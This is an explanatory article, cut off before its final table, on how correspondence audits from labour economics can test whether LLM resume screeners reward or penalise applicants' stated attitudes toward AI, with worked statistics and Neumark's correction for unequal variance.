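# Using correspondence audits to test whether LLM resume screeners favour or penalise attitudes toward AI

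## What is being tested, and why use a correspondence audit?

An LLM resume screener is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to score, rank, or accept and reject job applications. A correspondence audit tests how such decisions are made by sending in written applications that match in qualifications but differ in one attribute, then comparing the responses. Labour economists developed the method to detect discrimination by human employers, most famously racial discrimination, and researchers now use it on language models as well. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that audits are just as necessary when the screener is a language model, and that only the thing being audited has changed.

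The attribute can also be an opinion. One applicant writes that AI will improve the profession, another that people trust it too much. If the model screening them scores either applicant higher or lower for that view, someone gains or loses an interview over an opinion that may have little to do with the job, and the employer may never notice.

The number of employers that screen resumes with AI is not well known. In December 2025 SHRM, the US-based association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026* (its methodology note gives 1,722) and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. That figure covers any recruiting task, so the share that screens with AI can't be higher, though an SHRM article of April 2026 lists screening and matching resumes among the most common uses. Large employers were more likely to use AI somewhere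 in HR, at 60% of those with 5,000 or more staff against 33% of those with under 100. The share of applicants screened by AI may therefore be higher than the share of employers that screen with it. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives a much higher figure, 90% of US employers, but cites no source for it.

### What goes into a screener and what comes out

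The input is some description of the job, one or more applications, and instructions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) told each model that it was an HR hiring manager. Each prompt gave the firm, job title, location and date of a real posting, then one candidate's profile, and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. The model had to answer only "yes" or "no".

Other set-ups require a more detailed assessment. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues gave models the requirements of a teaching post, a resume and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. The models summarised the candidate, then rated experience, professionalism, fit and their overall recommendation from 1 to 5. A screener can also compare candidates. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), Mao,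 Guo and colleagues showed a model two candidates' self-introductions for the same job and had it pick the stronger one.

Commercial tools provide all this as a service. In the pipeline that Stanford HAI describes, applications go to an outside vendor whose models make predictions, and the employer receives a label of "recommend" or "do not recommend".

Older screening software learned its preferences from past applications that people had rated. As Gaebler and colleagues explain, a language model needs only a general description of the task, which makes it easy to set up but hard to predict. Neither the prompt that Gao and colleagues used nor the basic prompt in the study by Mao and colleagues mentions opinions about AI, so a model that gives weight to such opinions under those prompts does so without being instructed to.

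### Two resumes and one changed word

Suppose an applicant for an office coordinator job at a freight company has six years of experience, a business diploma and good references from two employers. The experimenter makes two copies of her resume. In one, the opening paragraph ends "I am optimistic about what AI will do for office work." The other copy replaces "optimistic" with "sceptical" and is otherwise identical. The screener receives each copy separately, with the same job posting and instructions.

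If the screener accepts the optimist and rejects the sceptic, the one word that differs between their CVs made the difference, provided the screener always gives the same answer to the same input. It may not. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested two recruitment platforms in 2026 and found that identical CVs received different scores on different attempts. Auditors deal with this by repeating the request or, where they can, by switching off the randomness in the model's choice of words.

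A single resume also reveals little about other resumes, so an audit uses hundreds or thousands and summarises them with a callback gap. The "callback" is the employer's phone call or email inviting the applicant to the next stage; for a language model it is the yes. With attitude as the attribute:

callback gap = (% of AI-favourable versions accepted) − (% of AI-sceptical versions accepted)

The audit measures the gap in acceptance rates between the two versions, in percentage points. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, the screener accepts only the favourable version in 45, accepts only the sceptical version in 15, and gives both versions the same answer in the other 940. The gap is 45 minus 15, divided by 1,000, or 3 percentage points in favour of the favourable version. A negative gap would mean that the sceptical version does better. If the screener gives marks, the audit compares the average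 mark for each version. If it picks between two candidates, the audit counts how often each version wins.

The direction of a bias is worth measuring even when it seems obvious, because studies of human employers may not predict it for a model. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs that differed only in whether the name was distinctively White or distinctively Black. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, much as human employers had in earlier field experiments. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

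Audits also rely on random assignment. A human recruiter would notice the same resume arriving twice, so an experimenter who audits people has to use similar resumes and choose at random which one carries which line. Over many applications, this spreads strong resumes and strict recruiters about evenly across the two versions, so a difference in responses too large to be luck must come from the line.

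A language model that handles each request separately doesn't remember earlier resumes, so an audit can send it two versions of the same resume that differ only in the detail being tested. Random selection is still useful. Gao and colleagues drew names at random from long lists so that the quirks of a single name would not determine the result. An attitude audit can likewise draw at random from a set of optimistic and sceptical sentences.

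### Attitude, familiarity, skill and authorship

The example changes only an opinion. Most real sentences about AI don't isolate an opinion so clearly, and four things are easy to confuse.

| What it is | Sample resume line |
|---|---|
| Attitude: what the applicant thinks of AI | "I am optimistic about what AI will do for office work." |
| Familiarity: whether the applicant has come across it | "Attended a half-day introduction to AI tools in 2025." |
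| Skill: whether the applicant can get good work out of it | "Set up an AI tool that sorts 400 invoices a day and cut its error rate by half." |
| Authorship: whether AI wrote the application | "Dynamic, results-driven professional with a proven record of cross-functional impact." |

Skill with AI and a favourable attitude toward it don't always go together. An engineer who spends her days looking for faults in AI systems may be very skilled with them and trust them less than her colleagues do. A manager may be enthusiastic about AI after seeing one demonstration.

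Authorship differs from the others because the sample line never mentions AI. Its style is one people associate with chatbots, but a person could have written it. AI authorship is also weak evidence of attitude. In the survey for CharityJob's *AI in Job Applications 2026*, 64% of 3,207 candidates in the UK charity sector had used AI to help with an application, and probably not all of them liked it. Yet AI authorship may affect scores by itself. Privacy International found that generic AI-written CVs scored above human-written ones even though they left out obvious information. If an experimenter's AI-friendly resumes also sound more machine-made, a callback gap could be due to their style rather than the attitude they express.

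Researchers also mix attitude toward AI with familiarity and competence. Mao and colleagues count familiarity as one dimension of attitude, along with enthusiasm and trust. In one prompt, they ask the screener for a single "AI attitude" score that covers both the candidate's stance on AI tools and evidence of competence with AI, so a keen beginner and a doubtful expert could get the same score. Their control candidate, who never mentions AI, is based on a description of someone unfamiliar with it, and therefore differs from an AI-trusting candidate in both attitude and familiarity.

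### Two reasons for a gap

Economists classify discrimination by the employer's reason for it. In taste-based discrimination, an employer treats a group worse even though he expects its members to be equally productive. For example, he rejects an AI sceptic who he thinks would do the job as well as an optimist. In statistical discrimination, an employer treats a group worse because he uses group membership to guess at productivity that the application does not show. For example, he has nothing against sceptics, but he expects them to be slow to learn the company's new software and sees nothing in the resume to suggest otherwise.

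Both taste-based and statistical discrimination can be defined for a language model without claiming that it has likes and dislikes. The discrimination is taste-based if the model gives the AI sceptic a lower score even when her resume leaves no doubt about her ability. It is statistical if the score falls because the model treats scepticism as a sign of weaker skills. Mao and colleagues allow for something like this when they write that part of the advantage of AI-related resumes may be "a legitimate skill inference" where the job calls for AI.

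The simple two-resume audit cannot separate a guess about skill from a penalty that remains when skill is not in question, since either would produce the same 3-point gap. The difference matters to an employer, who can check a guess about skill against how people perform once hired but cannot defend the other kind of penalty that way.

### Why the results of real applicants do not settle it

An experiment can separate the effect of an applicant's attitude toward AI from the effects of training, occupation and much else that a screener is supposed to consider. Past screening decisions would be easier to study, but people who like AI differ from people who don't in these other ways too. Direct figures on this are scarce, but SHRM has a related one on AI use. It found that by 2025, 73% of HR staff at director level and above had adopted AI at work, against 65% of those who managed nobody. If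 the same holds among applicants, AI users will have more senior resumes on average, and they would do better even if the screener ignored every word about AI.

Differences in occupation can distort the comparison even more. A screener might ignore attitudes toward AI and accept 10% of applicants for software jobs and 40% for nursing jobs. If 1,000 AI enthusiasts apply, 800 for software and 200 for nursing, 160 are accepted. If 1,000 sceptics apply, 200 for software and 800 for nursing, 340 are accepted. The records would show an acceptance rate 18 percentage points higher for sceptics, only because more of them applied for nursing jobs.

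Something similar has appeared in real data on race. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms and found clear racial disparities. It looked for adverse impact, which under the US rule of thumb means that a tool recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. Pooling all the vendor's recommendations showed no adverse impact, according to Stanford HAI, but analysing each position separately showed it in many jobs. Even with this much data, the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased, Stanford University (2026) reported.

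An analyst can and should compare only people who applied for the same job. That removes the nursing problem, but applicants still differ in training, experience and writing ability. Gaebler and colleagues faced this difficulty with 801 applicants to a single Texas school district. When they counted only the top mark as a pass, GPT-3.5 passed Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. When they lowered the pass mark by one, it passed White applicants more often, and when they lowered it by one more, the pass rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and the researchers could not tell whether any difference came from the model or from real differences in qualifications. They therefore ran a correspondence audit, in which they made eight versions of each application, changed the names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, and had the models mark each version.

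Hiring records don't show what applicants think of AI, which makes attitudes even harder to study. An analyst would have to rely on applicants who chose to mention their views, and they are unlikely to be typical. In an experiment, the researcher adds the opinion to the application, so applicants' reasons for mentioning it can't affect the results.

The audit tests whether changing only the attitude toward AI expressed in a resume changes the screener's decision, and in which direction. The test covers only what is written on the page, since the screener has no access to what the applicant privately believes. The decision is the screener's yes, score or choice, which may not determine who gets a job offer if a person reads the shortlist afterwards. The screener might favour enthusiasts, favour sceptics or ignore the attitude. Mao and colleagues found a penalty for AI-sceptical resumes.

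## How did labour economists build and validate the design?

The correspondence audit grew out of experiments by British sociologists, who at first sent people to employers instead of written applications. In 1966 Political and Economic Planning (PEP), a research institute, set out to measure racial discrimination in jobs, housing and other areas that the Race Relations Act of 1965 did not cover. As Gaddis recounts in *Audit Studies* (2018), W. W. Daniel and his team doubted that surveys and interviews alone would give an accurate picture or convince readers who already held strong views, so they decided to send out their own applicants and record what happened.

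### From actors to letters

PEP hired professional actors and sent them to the same employers in threes: a white English applicant, a white Hungarian immigrant, and a West Indian or Asian immigrant. Including a white immigrant helped separate the effect of colour from the effect of being foreign. At firms that immigrants had accused of discrimination, 15 of 40 white English actors got a positive response, against 10 of 40 Hungarians and 1 of 40 West Indians or Asians, according to the British Academy's *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market*. The table of these tests in Riach and Rich's *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (2002) implies higher counts for all three groups but the same ranking. PEP chose these firms because of the complaints, so the results don't show how common discrimination was across Britain.

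PEP relied on its actors to seem equally keen and competent at every interview. But an employer who meets two people will notice many differences between them, and a researcher can't rule out that some affected the decision. The actors also knew what the experiment was for. In 1969 the sociologist Robin Ward warned that minority testers might, perhaps without meaning to, behave in ways that helped to prove discrimination.

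Both problems came up again in the United States. In 1989 the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, sent matched Hispanic and white testers to apply for almost 300 entry-level jobs in Chicago and San Diego. A year later it ran nearly 450 audits with Black and white testers in Chicago and Washington. White testers did better in both experiments. American audits of this kind typically matched testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and trained them for several days.

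The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman replied that nobody could show that the two testers in a pair looked equal to an employer. They also found that the testers' training had covered "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States", as Neumark notes in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012). Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), point out that researchers could afford only a few pairs of testers, so one badly matched pair could drive the whole result.

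Audits that use written applications don't need testers. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke ran the first audit of this kind in 1969, sending two letters to each of 128 white-collar vacancies in England. One letter came from a British-born white applicant and the other from an Asian, West Indian, Cypriot or Australian applicant. The researchers alternated the two letters between the groups so that a better-written letter wouldn't favour either group. Using letters prevents testers' motives from affecting the results, and anyone can read the letters afterwards to check how well they match. However, researchers can't observe what happens after the invitation to interview, or study jobs that people get without applying in writing.

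Jowell and Prescott-Clarke's results also show that the measured level of discrimination depends on whether an auditor counts double rejections. At 32 of the vacancies, one applicant was white and the other Asian. Employers invited only the white applicant in 14 cases, only the Asian applicant in 1, both in 11 and neither in 6. The 15 cases in which only one applicant was invited are called discordant pairs, and white applicants were favoured in 13 more of them than Asian applicants. Dividing that difference by all 32 vacancies gives a callback gap of 41 percentage points. Riach and Rich leave out the 6 employers who invited nobody, so they divide by 26 and get "net discrimination" of 50%. They argue that a double rejection is not evidence of equal treatment, because an employer may turn down both applicants before race can affect the decision, for example if the letters arrived late.

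The callback gap measures how much the signal changes an applicant's chances of a callback. Net discrimination measures how much the signal affects which applicant is favoured, among pairs where the employer calls back at least one. The two measures differ most when callbacks are rare, as they were in the best-known American experiment.

### Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 made-up resumes in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. Half the resumes had a distinctively White name and half had a distinctively Black one.

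To choose the names, the researchers searched the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. In public places around Chicago, they then asked 30 people about each name, including what race they thought a person with that name was, and dropped the names that people didn't associate with the intended race. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, for example, because many people don't hear them as distinctively Black names, although they are in the birth records. The final list had nine names for each combination of race and sex.

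They also varied the quality of the resumes, sending most employers two of higher quality and two of lower. The better ones had more experience (8.3 years on average, against 7.4), fewer gaps in employment, and extras such as volunteering, an honour or a certificate. The researchers kept the extras modest so that no applicant would look overqualified. In each set, they gave a Black name to one randomly chosen resume at each quality level.

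| Resumes | Callback rate, White names | Callback rate, Black names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% | 1.50 |
| Boston | 11.63% | 7.76% | 1.50 |
| Chicago | 8.06% | 5.40% | 1.49 |
| Women | 9.89% | 6.63% | 1.49 |
| Men | 8.87% | 5.83% | 1.52 |
| Lower quality | 8.50% | 6.19% | 1.37 |
| Higher quality | 10.79% | 6.70% | 1.61 |

The overall gap of 3.2 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan calculate that a White name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience. At the level of the advertisement, 83% of employers called nobody. White applicants received more callbacks at 8.4% of the advertisements and Black applicants at 3.5%. If we leave out the employers who called nobody, as Riach and Rich prefer, the same data give a net discrimination rate of about 30%, much the same as in many of the British tests.

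The results by resume quality are less certain than the overall callback gap. A better resume raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for White names and only 0.5 for Black names, and Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that Black applicants gain less from improving their credentials. One explanation they offer is that busy recruiters see a Black name and read no further. However, the difference between the two gains is 1.8 points, with a standard error (the typical size of an error due to luck) of about 1.6, so it could easily be due to chance. Varying quality was still useful, because Neumark later used the variation to address the Heckman–Siegelman critique, which says that a callback gap can arise or vanish because groups differ in the spread of unseen productivity.

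### Building resumes from random parts

An experimenter who writes every resume by hand may give one group slightly better ones without noticing. Bertrand and Mullainathan guarded against this by separating the writing from the assignment of names. They started with real resumes, at least six months old, from two job sites and removed the names and contact details. They used Boston resumes as templates for Chicago and vice versa, swapping in local schools and employers, so that no employer would recognise the original job seeker. They sorted the resumes by quality before adding names, then drew names, street addresses, fonts, layouts and cover-letter styles at random.

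Any resume feature assigned independently at random can be studied as its own experiment. Addresses were assigned this way, and an applicant from an area with 10 percentage points more college graduates was about half a percentage point more likely to get a callback. Features assigned as a bundle can't be studied separately like this. In the same experiment, 92% of the higher-quality resumes had an email address and only 3% of the lower-quality ones did, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent benefit of an email address came from the rest of a good resume.

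Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), went further and assigned almost every part of the application independently. Each applicant got a local high school, a date of birth, two or three earlier jobs with nearby employers, and a page layout. Half got a two-year college degree. Where an employer required a personality test, the researchers randomised the answers too, while making sure the applicant passed. Software assembled the applications and, after the first stage of the experiment, submitted most of them.

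Random assignment balances the groups only on average. By chance, slightly fewer of their White-named applicants had the college degree (47.6% against 48.5%), and the researchers adjusted for the difference. Combining résumé parts at random can also produce an implausible applicant. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants, nearly three times the rate in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, which is the best reassurance that the applicants seemed realistic.

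### Matched pairs or single applications

In some audits, researchers send each employer two or more matched applications. In others, they send only one and randomly choose which version each employer gets. A matched design needs fewer applications because it compares responses from the same employer, so differences in how strict employers are cancel out.

The earlier example of 1,000 pairs, with 45 going one way, 15 the other and a gap of 3 points, shows how much this can help. With *n* pairs, of which *b* go one way and *c* the other, the standard error of the gap is:

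√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The standard error comes to 0.8 points, so the 3-point gap is nearly four times as large and very unlikely to be luck. If the screener accepted both versions in 240 of the remaining pairs, the acceptance rates would be 28.5% and 25.5%. If an experimenter found the same two rates by sending one application to each of 2,000 employers, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and the 3-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

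The main argument for sending each employer a single application is secrecy. Gaddis notes that it lowers the risk that an employer will become suspicious and discover the experiment. An employer who suspects a test may discriminate less than usual, which would make the study understate discrimination. Kline and colleagues kept pairs but left a day or two between them. Matched applicants could also compete with each other for the same interview slot. Bertrand and Mullainathan thought this unlikely to matter because firms seemed to receive hundreds of resumes per advertisement, so four more would hardly change the competition. Neither problem arises with a language model that handles each request separately, so an audit of such a model can use pairs and keep their precision.

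### Differences between employers

Kline and colleagues designed their experiment to find out which employers discriminated, which Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do because they sent too few resumes to any one employer. Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to 108 of the largest US employers, aiming for 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with one Black and one White name in each pair.

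Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for the other parts of the resume, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Relative to the contact rate for Black names, the gaps differ much more (9% against 50%), mostly because employers contacted so many more applicants of both races in the later experiment. Comparing only the relative gaps can therefore make it look as if discrimination had nearly disappeared.

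Companies differed a great deal. Some of the spread in their measured gaps was luck, since even 108 identical companies would produce 108 slightly different results. Kline and colleagues estimated how much luck to expect and took it away:

variance of true gaps ≈ variance of measured gaps − average squared standard error

The square root of the remaining variance is the standard deviation of the gap across firms, 1.9 percentage points. The researchers checked this estimate by comparing each firm's gaps across waves of the experiment, which gave 1.6 points, and across states, which gave 1.8. The differences between firms were therefore fairly stable over time and place.

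A standard deviation of 1.9 around an average of 2.1 means that many companies had small gaps and a few had very large ones. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. In 2024 HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers on average* reported that the worst companies, many of them in the car industry, offered interviews to White applicants 23% more often than to Black applicants. Gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran the companies' application websites, so Kline and colleagues consider screening algorithms unlikely to explain the differences.

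Men and women had almost exactly the same contact rate overall, but the gap between them varied across firms with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, larger than for race. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and these biases largely cancelled out in the average. An audit of AI attitudes that pooled several screeners could miss opposite biases in the same way.

### Do other researchers get the same result?

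Correspondence audits cannot be checked against a measure of discrimination already known to be accurate, so the evidence that the design works is indirect and varies in quality.

Replication is the strongest part of the design's validation. By 2002 researchers had run field experiments on discrimination in ten countries, and Riach and Rich found that net discrimination against Black and Asian applicants reached 30% or more in seven of eight British studies. The International Labour Office found significant discrimination against minorities in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. The review *Racial discrimination in Britain, 1969–2017* found modest discrimination against white minorities of European heritage and much more against the main non-white groups, which suggests a more specific pattern than a general preference for locals. In the United States, Fronteras Desk's *Research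 Shows Racial Discrimination Still At Play In Job Hiring* reported that about 25 years of experiments showed no improvement.

The direction of the racial gap in callbacks replicates much better than its size. Kline and colleagues cite an analysis of recent US experiments in which White applicants typically received 36% more callbacks, four times their own figure. They suggest that their gap may be smaller because very large employers discriminate less and because high contact rates shrink the relative gap. Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence when the studies share materials. Kline and colleagues built their list of first names on Bertrand and Mullainathan's, adding ten names per group from North Carolina speeding tickets. If the older names conveyed something besides race, the same problem would affect much of the new experiment.

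### What does a name tell an employer?

Social class is the obvious alternative explanation. An employer who reads "Latoya" may picture someone from a poor family, and might treat a White applicant from a poor family just as badly. To test this, Bertrand and Mullainathan calculated the share of Massachusetts babies with each first name whose mothers had finished high school, and compared it with the name's callback rate. The table gives a name with the lowest and a name with the highest callback rate in each group.

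| Name | Group | Callback rate | Mothers who finished high school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | White women | 7.9% | 96.6% |
| Kristen | White women | 13.1% | 93.4% |
| Aisha | Black women | 2.2% | 77.2% |
| Ebony | Black women | 9.6% | 65.6% |
| Todd | White men | 5.9% | 87.7% |
| Brad | White men | 15.9% | 90.5% |
| Rasheed | Black men | 3.0% | 77.3% |
| Jermaine | Black men | 9.6% | 57.5% |

In all four groups, names more common among children of better-educated mothers got slightly fewer callbacks, though the relationship was never statistically significant. If employers were reacting to class, those names should have got more. A better address also didn't help Black applicants more than White ones, although it should have if employers were worried mainly about background.

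This is a weak test, though. It uses at most nine names per group, with about 200 resumes for each woman's name and 70 for each man's, so a name's callback rate could easily be off by a few points. Ebony had a higher callback rate than Emily, but that difference is weak evidence. Kline and colleagues had roughly 1,100 applications per first name and still found no significant differences between names of the same race and sex.

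Both experiments compare names within a race, however, so they can't detect an employer who assumes that everyone with a distinctively Black name is poor. The names may also have encouraged that assumption. The share of girls whose mothers had finished high school differed by 31 percentage points between the White and Black names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, compared with 14 points between all White and Black girls born in the state. The evidence therefore counts against employers responding to small differences in class between names, but it can't fully separate race from a stereotype about class that goes with it.

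Some names were also weak signals of race. Only about two-thirds of the people surveyed took Neil and Brendan to be White, while 90% or more identified nearly all of the Black names as Black. An employer who misses the signal can't act on it, which makes the measured gap smaller. For a sentence about AI, researchers need to check both whether readers recognise the attitude and what else they infer from it.

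### From callback to job offer

Bertrand and Mullainathan call their own outcome measure, callbacks, crude because a callback is only a step towards a job, though they expected fewer interviews to mean fewer offers. Quillian, Lee and Oliver, in *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers* (2018), collected the experiments that followed applicants through to job offers.

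Quillian and colleagues found 12 hiring experiments that recorded both callbacks and job offers, covering more than 8,300 applications. Majority applicants received 52% more callbacks than comparable minority applicants and 128% more job offers. Dividing the offer ratio by the callback ratio (2.28 by 1.52) suggests that, among applicants who got a callback, those from the majority were about 50% more likely to receive an offer. On this evidence, callback gaps persist through to job offers but understate the final difference. They are also a poor predictor of the additional discrimination after the callback, which was unrelated to the amount before it.

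The International Labour Office tests seem to contradict this. Riach and Rich report that the first stage of hiring accounted for nearly 90% of all the discrimination found in each country except Germany, where the share was about two-thirds. The method of counting probably explains much of the conflict, because the Labour Office researchers stopped a test as soon as an employer rejected one of the two applicants. A minority applicant who failed to get an interview counted as a first-stage case and never reached the second stage, where he might have met more discrimination.

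Neither set of results is as well controlled as those from a written audit. Employers usually interview applicants before making an offer, so testers have to attend in person. Those testers are imperfectly matched and may be motivated to produce a particular result, problems that written applications avoid.

A French study gives reason to doubt that equal callback rates prove fair hiring. For *When Correspondence Studies Fail to Detect Hiring Discrimination* (2019), Cahuc, Carcillo and colleagues sent out applications from fictitious low-skilled workers. In the private sector, applicants of North African origin were half as likely to get a callback as those of French origin, while in the public sector origin made no difference. Yet when the researchers surveyed recruiters, they found similarly strong negative attitudes towards North Africans in both sectors. Their model of hiring, fitted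 to the data, implies that discrimination in callbacks is a poor predictor of discrimination in hiring. Because they relied on this model rather than on observed job offers, the study does not measure how often equal callback rates are misleading.

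## When does a callback gap fail to show discrimination?

A callback gap shows that a signal changed an employer's decisions, but not why. The obvious explanation is that the employer thinks less of one group. Yet a gap can also arise when an employer has nothing against either group and believes them equally able on average, and a real penalty can leave no gap at all. Neumark explains this with a simple hiring rule. An employer calls an applicant back if:

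shown quality + unseen quality − penalty > threshold

Shown quality is what the resume reveals about the applicant's likely productivity, such as experience and training. Unseen quality is everything else that affects productivity, such as patience with customers. The penalty is the amount an employer takes off for belonging to a group, and the threshold is the standard applicants must reach. An auditor gives both groups the same shown quality to measure the penalty. But unseen quality may differ between the groups, or the employer may believe it does.

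### Guesses about average ability

Imagine an employer who gives each applicant a mark instead of a yes or no, and whose mark equals the left-hand side of the rule. When an auditor averages the marks over many matched pairs, shown quality cancels out, which leaves:

average gap = penalty + difference in average unseen quality

If the employer lowers AI sceptics' marks by 0.1 through taste-based discrimination and by another 0.2 through statistical discrimination, the audit shows only the total of 0.3. For race, Neumark accepts measuring only the total because US law forbids both kinds of discrimination.

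Matching the resumes can even prompt such guesses. Neumark gives the example of an older applicant whose resume shows only as much experience as a younger applicant's. Employers are likely to think badly of the older applicant for having so little.

### How unequal spread creates a gap

The Heckman–Siegelman critique concerns yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the employer penalises neither group and both have the same average unseen quality, but one group varies more. An applicant with a weak resume deserves a callback only if her unseen quality is unusually high, which is more common in the more varied group. An applicant with a strong resume deserves one unless her unseen quality is unusually low, which is also more common in that group. The more varied group therefore gets more callbacks than the other group in an audit that uses weak resumes, and fewer in one that uses strong resumes.

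If unseen quality follows a bell curve centred on zero, the rule becomes:

callback rate = Φ((shown quality − penalty − threshold) / spread)

Here the spread is the standard deviation of unseen quality, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Let the spread be 1.25 for AI sceptics and 1 for applicants who favour AI. (Sceptics might vary more if they include both experts who know the faults of AI and people who have never tried it.) With no penalty and equal averages, the callback rates are:

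| Shown quality, compared with the threshold | AI-favourable | AI-sceptical | Callback gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below | 2.3% | 5.5% | −3.2 |
| 1 below | 15.9% | 21.2% | −5.3 |
| Equal | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 above | 84.1% | 78.8% | +5.3 |
| 2 above | 97.7% | 94.5% | +3.2 |

The same employers would appear biased towards sceptics if an auditor sent resumes one unit below the threshold, and equally biased against them if the resumes were one unit above it.

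If sceptics also face a real penalty of 0.25, their callback rate with the weaker resumes falls to Φ(−1.25/1.25), or 15.9%. This is the same rate as for applicants who favour AI, so the audit finds no gap. With the stronger resumes, the sceptics' rate falls to 72.6%, nearly 12 points below the rate for applicants who favour AI.

Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, used this argument against the American audits that sent testers to employers in person. In Chicago, only the white tester got the job in 9.6% of audits, and only the Black tester did in 4.5%. The figures for Washington were 19.1% and 5.8%, while in Denver Black testers did slightly better than white testers. Heckman suggested that the quality level the researchers had chosen could explain the whole pattern. That is possible, but Neumark replies that nobody knows which group varies more or how the testers compared with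 the real applicants. Researchers also have reasons to set quality high, since weak applicants get too few callbacks to study, and to set it low, since strong applicants may look overqualified.

### Is a gap caused by spread still discrimination?

This could also be called discrimination, since the applicant loses a callback either way. Neumark calls it "second-moment" statistical discrimination because it rests on beliefs about a group's variance rather than its average. He still wants to separate it from the penalty, partly because, as far as he knows, the legal literature doesn't treat assumptions about variance as discriminatory. His stronger reason is that an audit exaggerates the effect by sending out resumes of nearly the same quality, whereas real applicants range from weak to strong.

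The worked example partly supports him. If shown quality varies among applicants with a standard deviation of 2, around the same average of 1 below the threshold, the false bias towards sceptics shrinks from 5.3 points to 0.8. It disappears only if the average applicant is exactly at the threshold, so an employer who rejects most applicants would still treat the two groups slightly differently.

Employers who dislike risk might avoid the more varied group regardless of the quality of the resume. *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) looked for signs of this in earlier experiments. The group that got fewer callbacks was the more varied one in only about half of the paper's estimates, so dislike of risk can't be the general explanation.

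### Neumark's correction

Researchers can recover the penalty by varying the qualifications on the resumes and comparing how much they help each group. A qualification makes less difference to whether an applicant clears the threshold when unseen quality varies a lot in the applicant's group.

Take the example with the hidden penalty of 0.25, and suppose an auditor sends out both the weaker and the stronger resumes. The calculation goes as follows:

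1. Convert each callback rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Applicants who favour AI go from 15.9% to 84.1%, which is from −1 to +1, a rise of 2. Sceptics go from 15.9% to 72.6%, which is from −1 to +0.6, a rise of 1.6.
2. Divide the two rises. The same improvement in the resume moved one group by 2 and the other by 1.6, so the spread among sceptics is 2/1.6 = 1.25 times as large.
3. Undo the effect of the spread. With the weaker resumes, sceptics are at −1, and −1 × 1.25 = −1.25. Applicants who favour AI are at −1. The difference of 0.25 is the penalty.

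Researchers fit a heteroskedastic probit to all the resumes at once. This is a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that lets the spread of unobserved factors differ between groups.

The method assumes that employers call back applicants whose perceived productivity is above a threshold, which is not true of an employer who wants the applicant closest to some ideal skill level. It also assumes a particular distribution of unseen quality, usually the bell curve. Most importantly, it assumes that at least one qualification affects callbacks and adds the same amount to perceived productivity in both groups. If a degree counts for less when a sceptic has it, the difference will look like a wider spread of unseen quality among sceptics. If the resumes vary in several qualifications, a researcher can partly check this last assumption, because each qualification should give the same ratio of spreads.

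Neumark tested the correction on simulated applicants. When the simulated employers did not discriminate, an ordinary analysis still produced false effects of up to about 10 points in either direction, depending on the quality of the resumes. The correction removed these effects. He then violated the correction's assumption by making the qualification count for more in one group. The correction still found no discrimination when there was none, but it got the size wrong when there was some. He warns that the results are less clear-cut when the threshold differs from average unseen quality, as it usually will.

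### What the correction does to earlier findings

Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, in which better resumes had helped White applicants more than Black ones. In his model, this implies that employers saw a wider spread among Black applicants. He estimated that it was 1.15 to 1.37 times as wide as among White applicants, depending on which resumes and controls he included. The correction increased the callback gap from 3.0 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6. This fits the worked example, where using weak resumes favours the more varied group and so hides part of the penalty.

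The larger figure is much less certain than the original. The standard error rose from 0.6 or 0.7 points to about 4, and the ratio of spreads was not significantly different from 1 in any version. The finding that drives the correction also has another possible explanation. If recruiters stop reading at a Black name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested, qualifications really do count for less on a Black applicant's resume and the key assumption fails. Comparing several qualifications would not reveal this, because a recruiter who stops reading ignores all of them about equally.

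Neumark and Rich applied the correction to every experiment they could find with suitable data on race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Six were on jobs, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's, and four were on rented housing. The job experiments gave 13 estimates. In the table, a positive gap means the named group got fewer callbacks than the majority or comparison group, and the ratio compares the named group's spread with the other group's.

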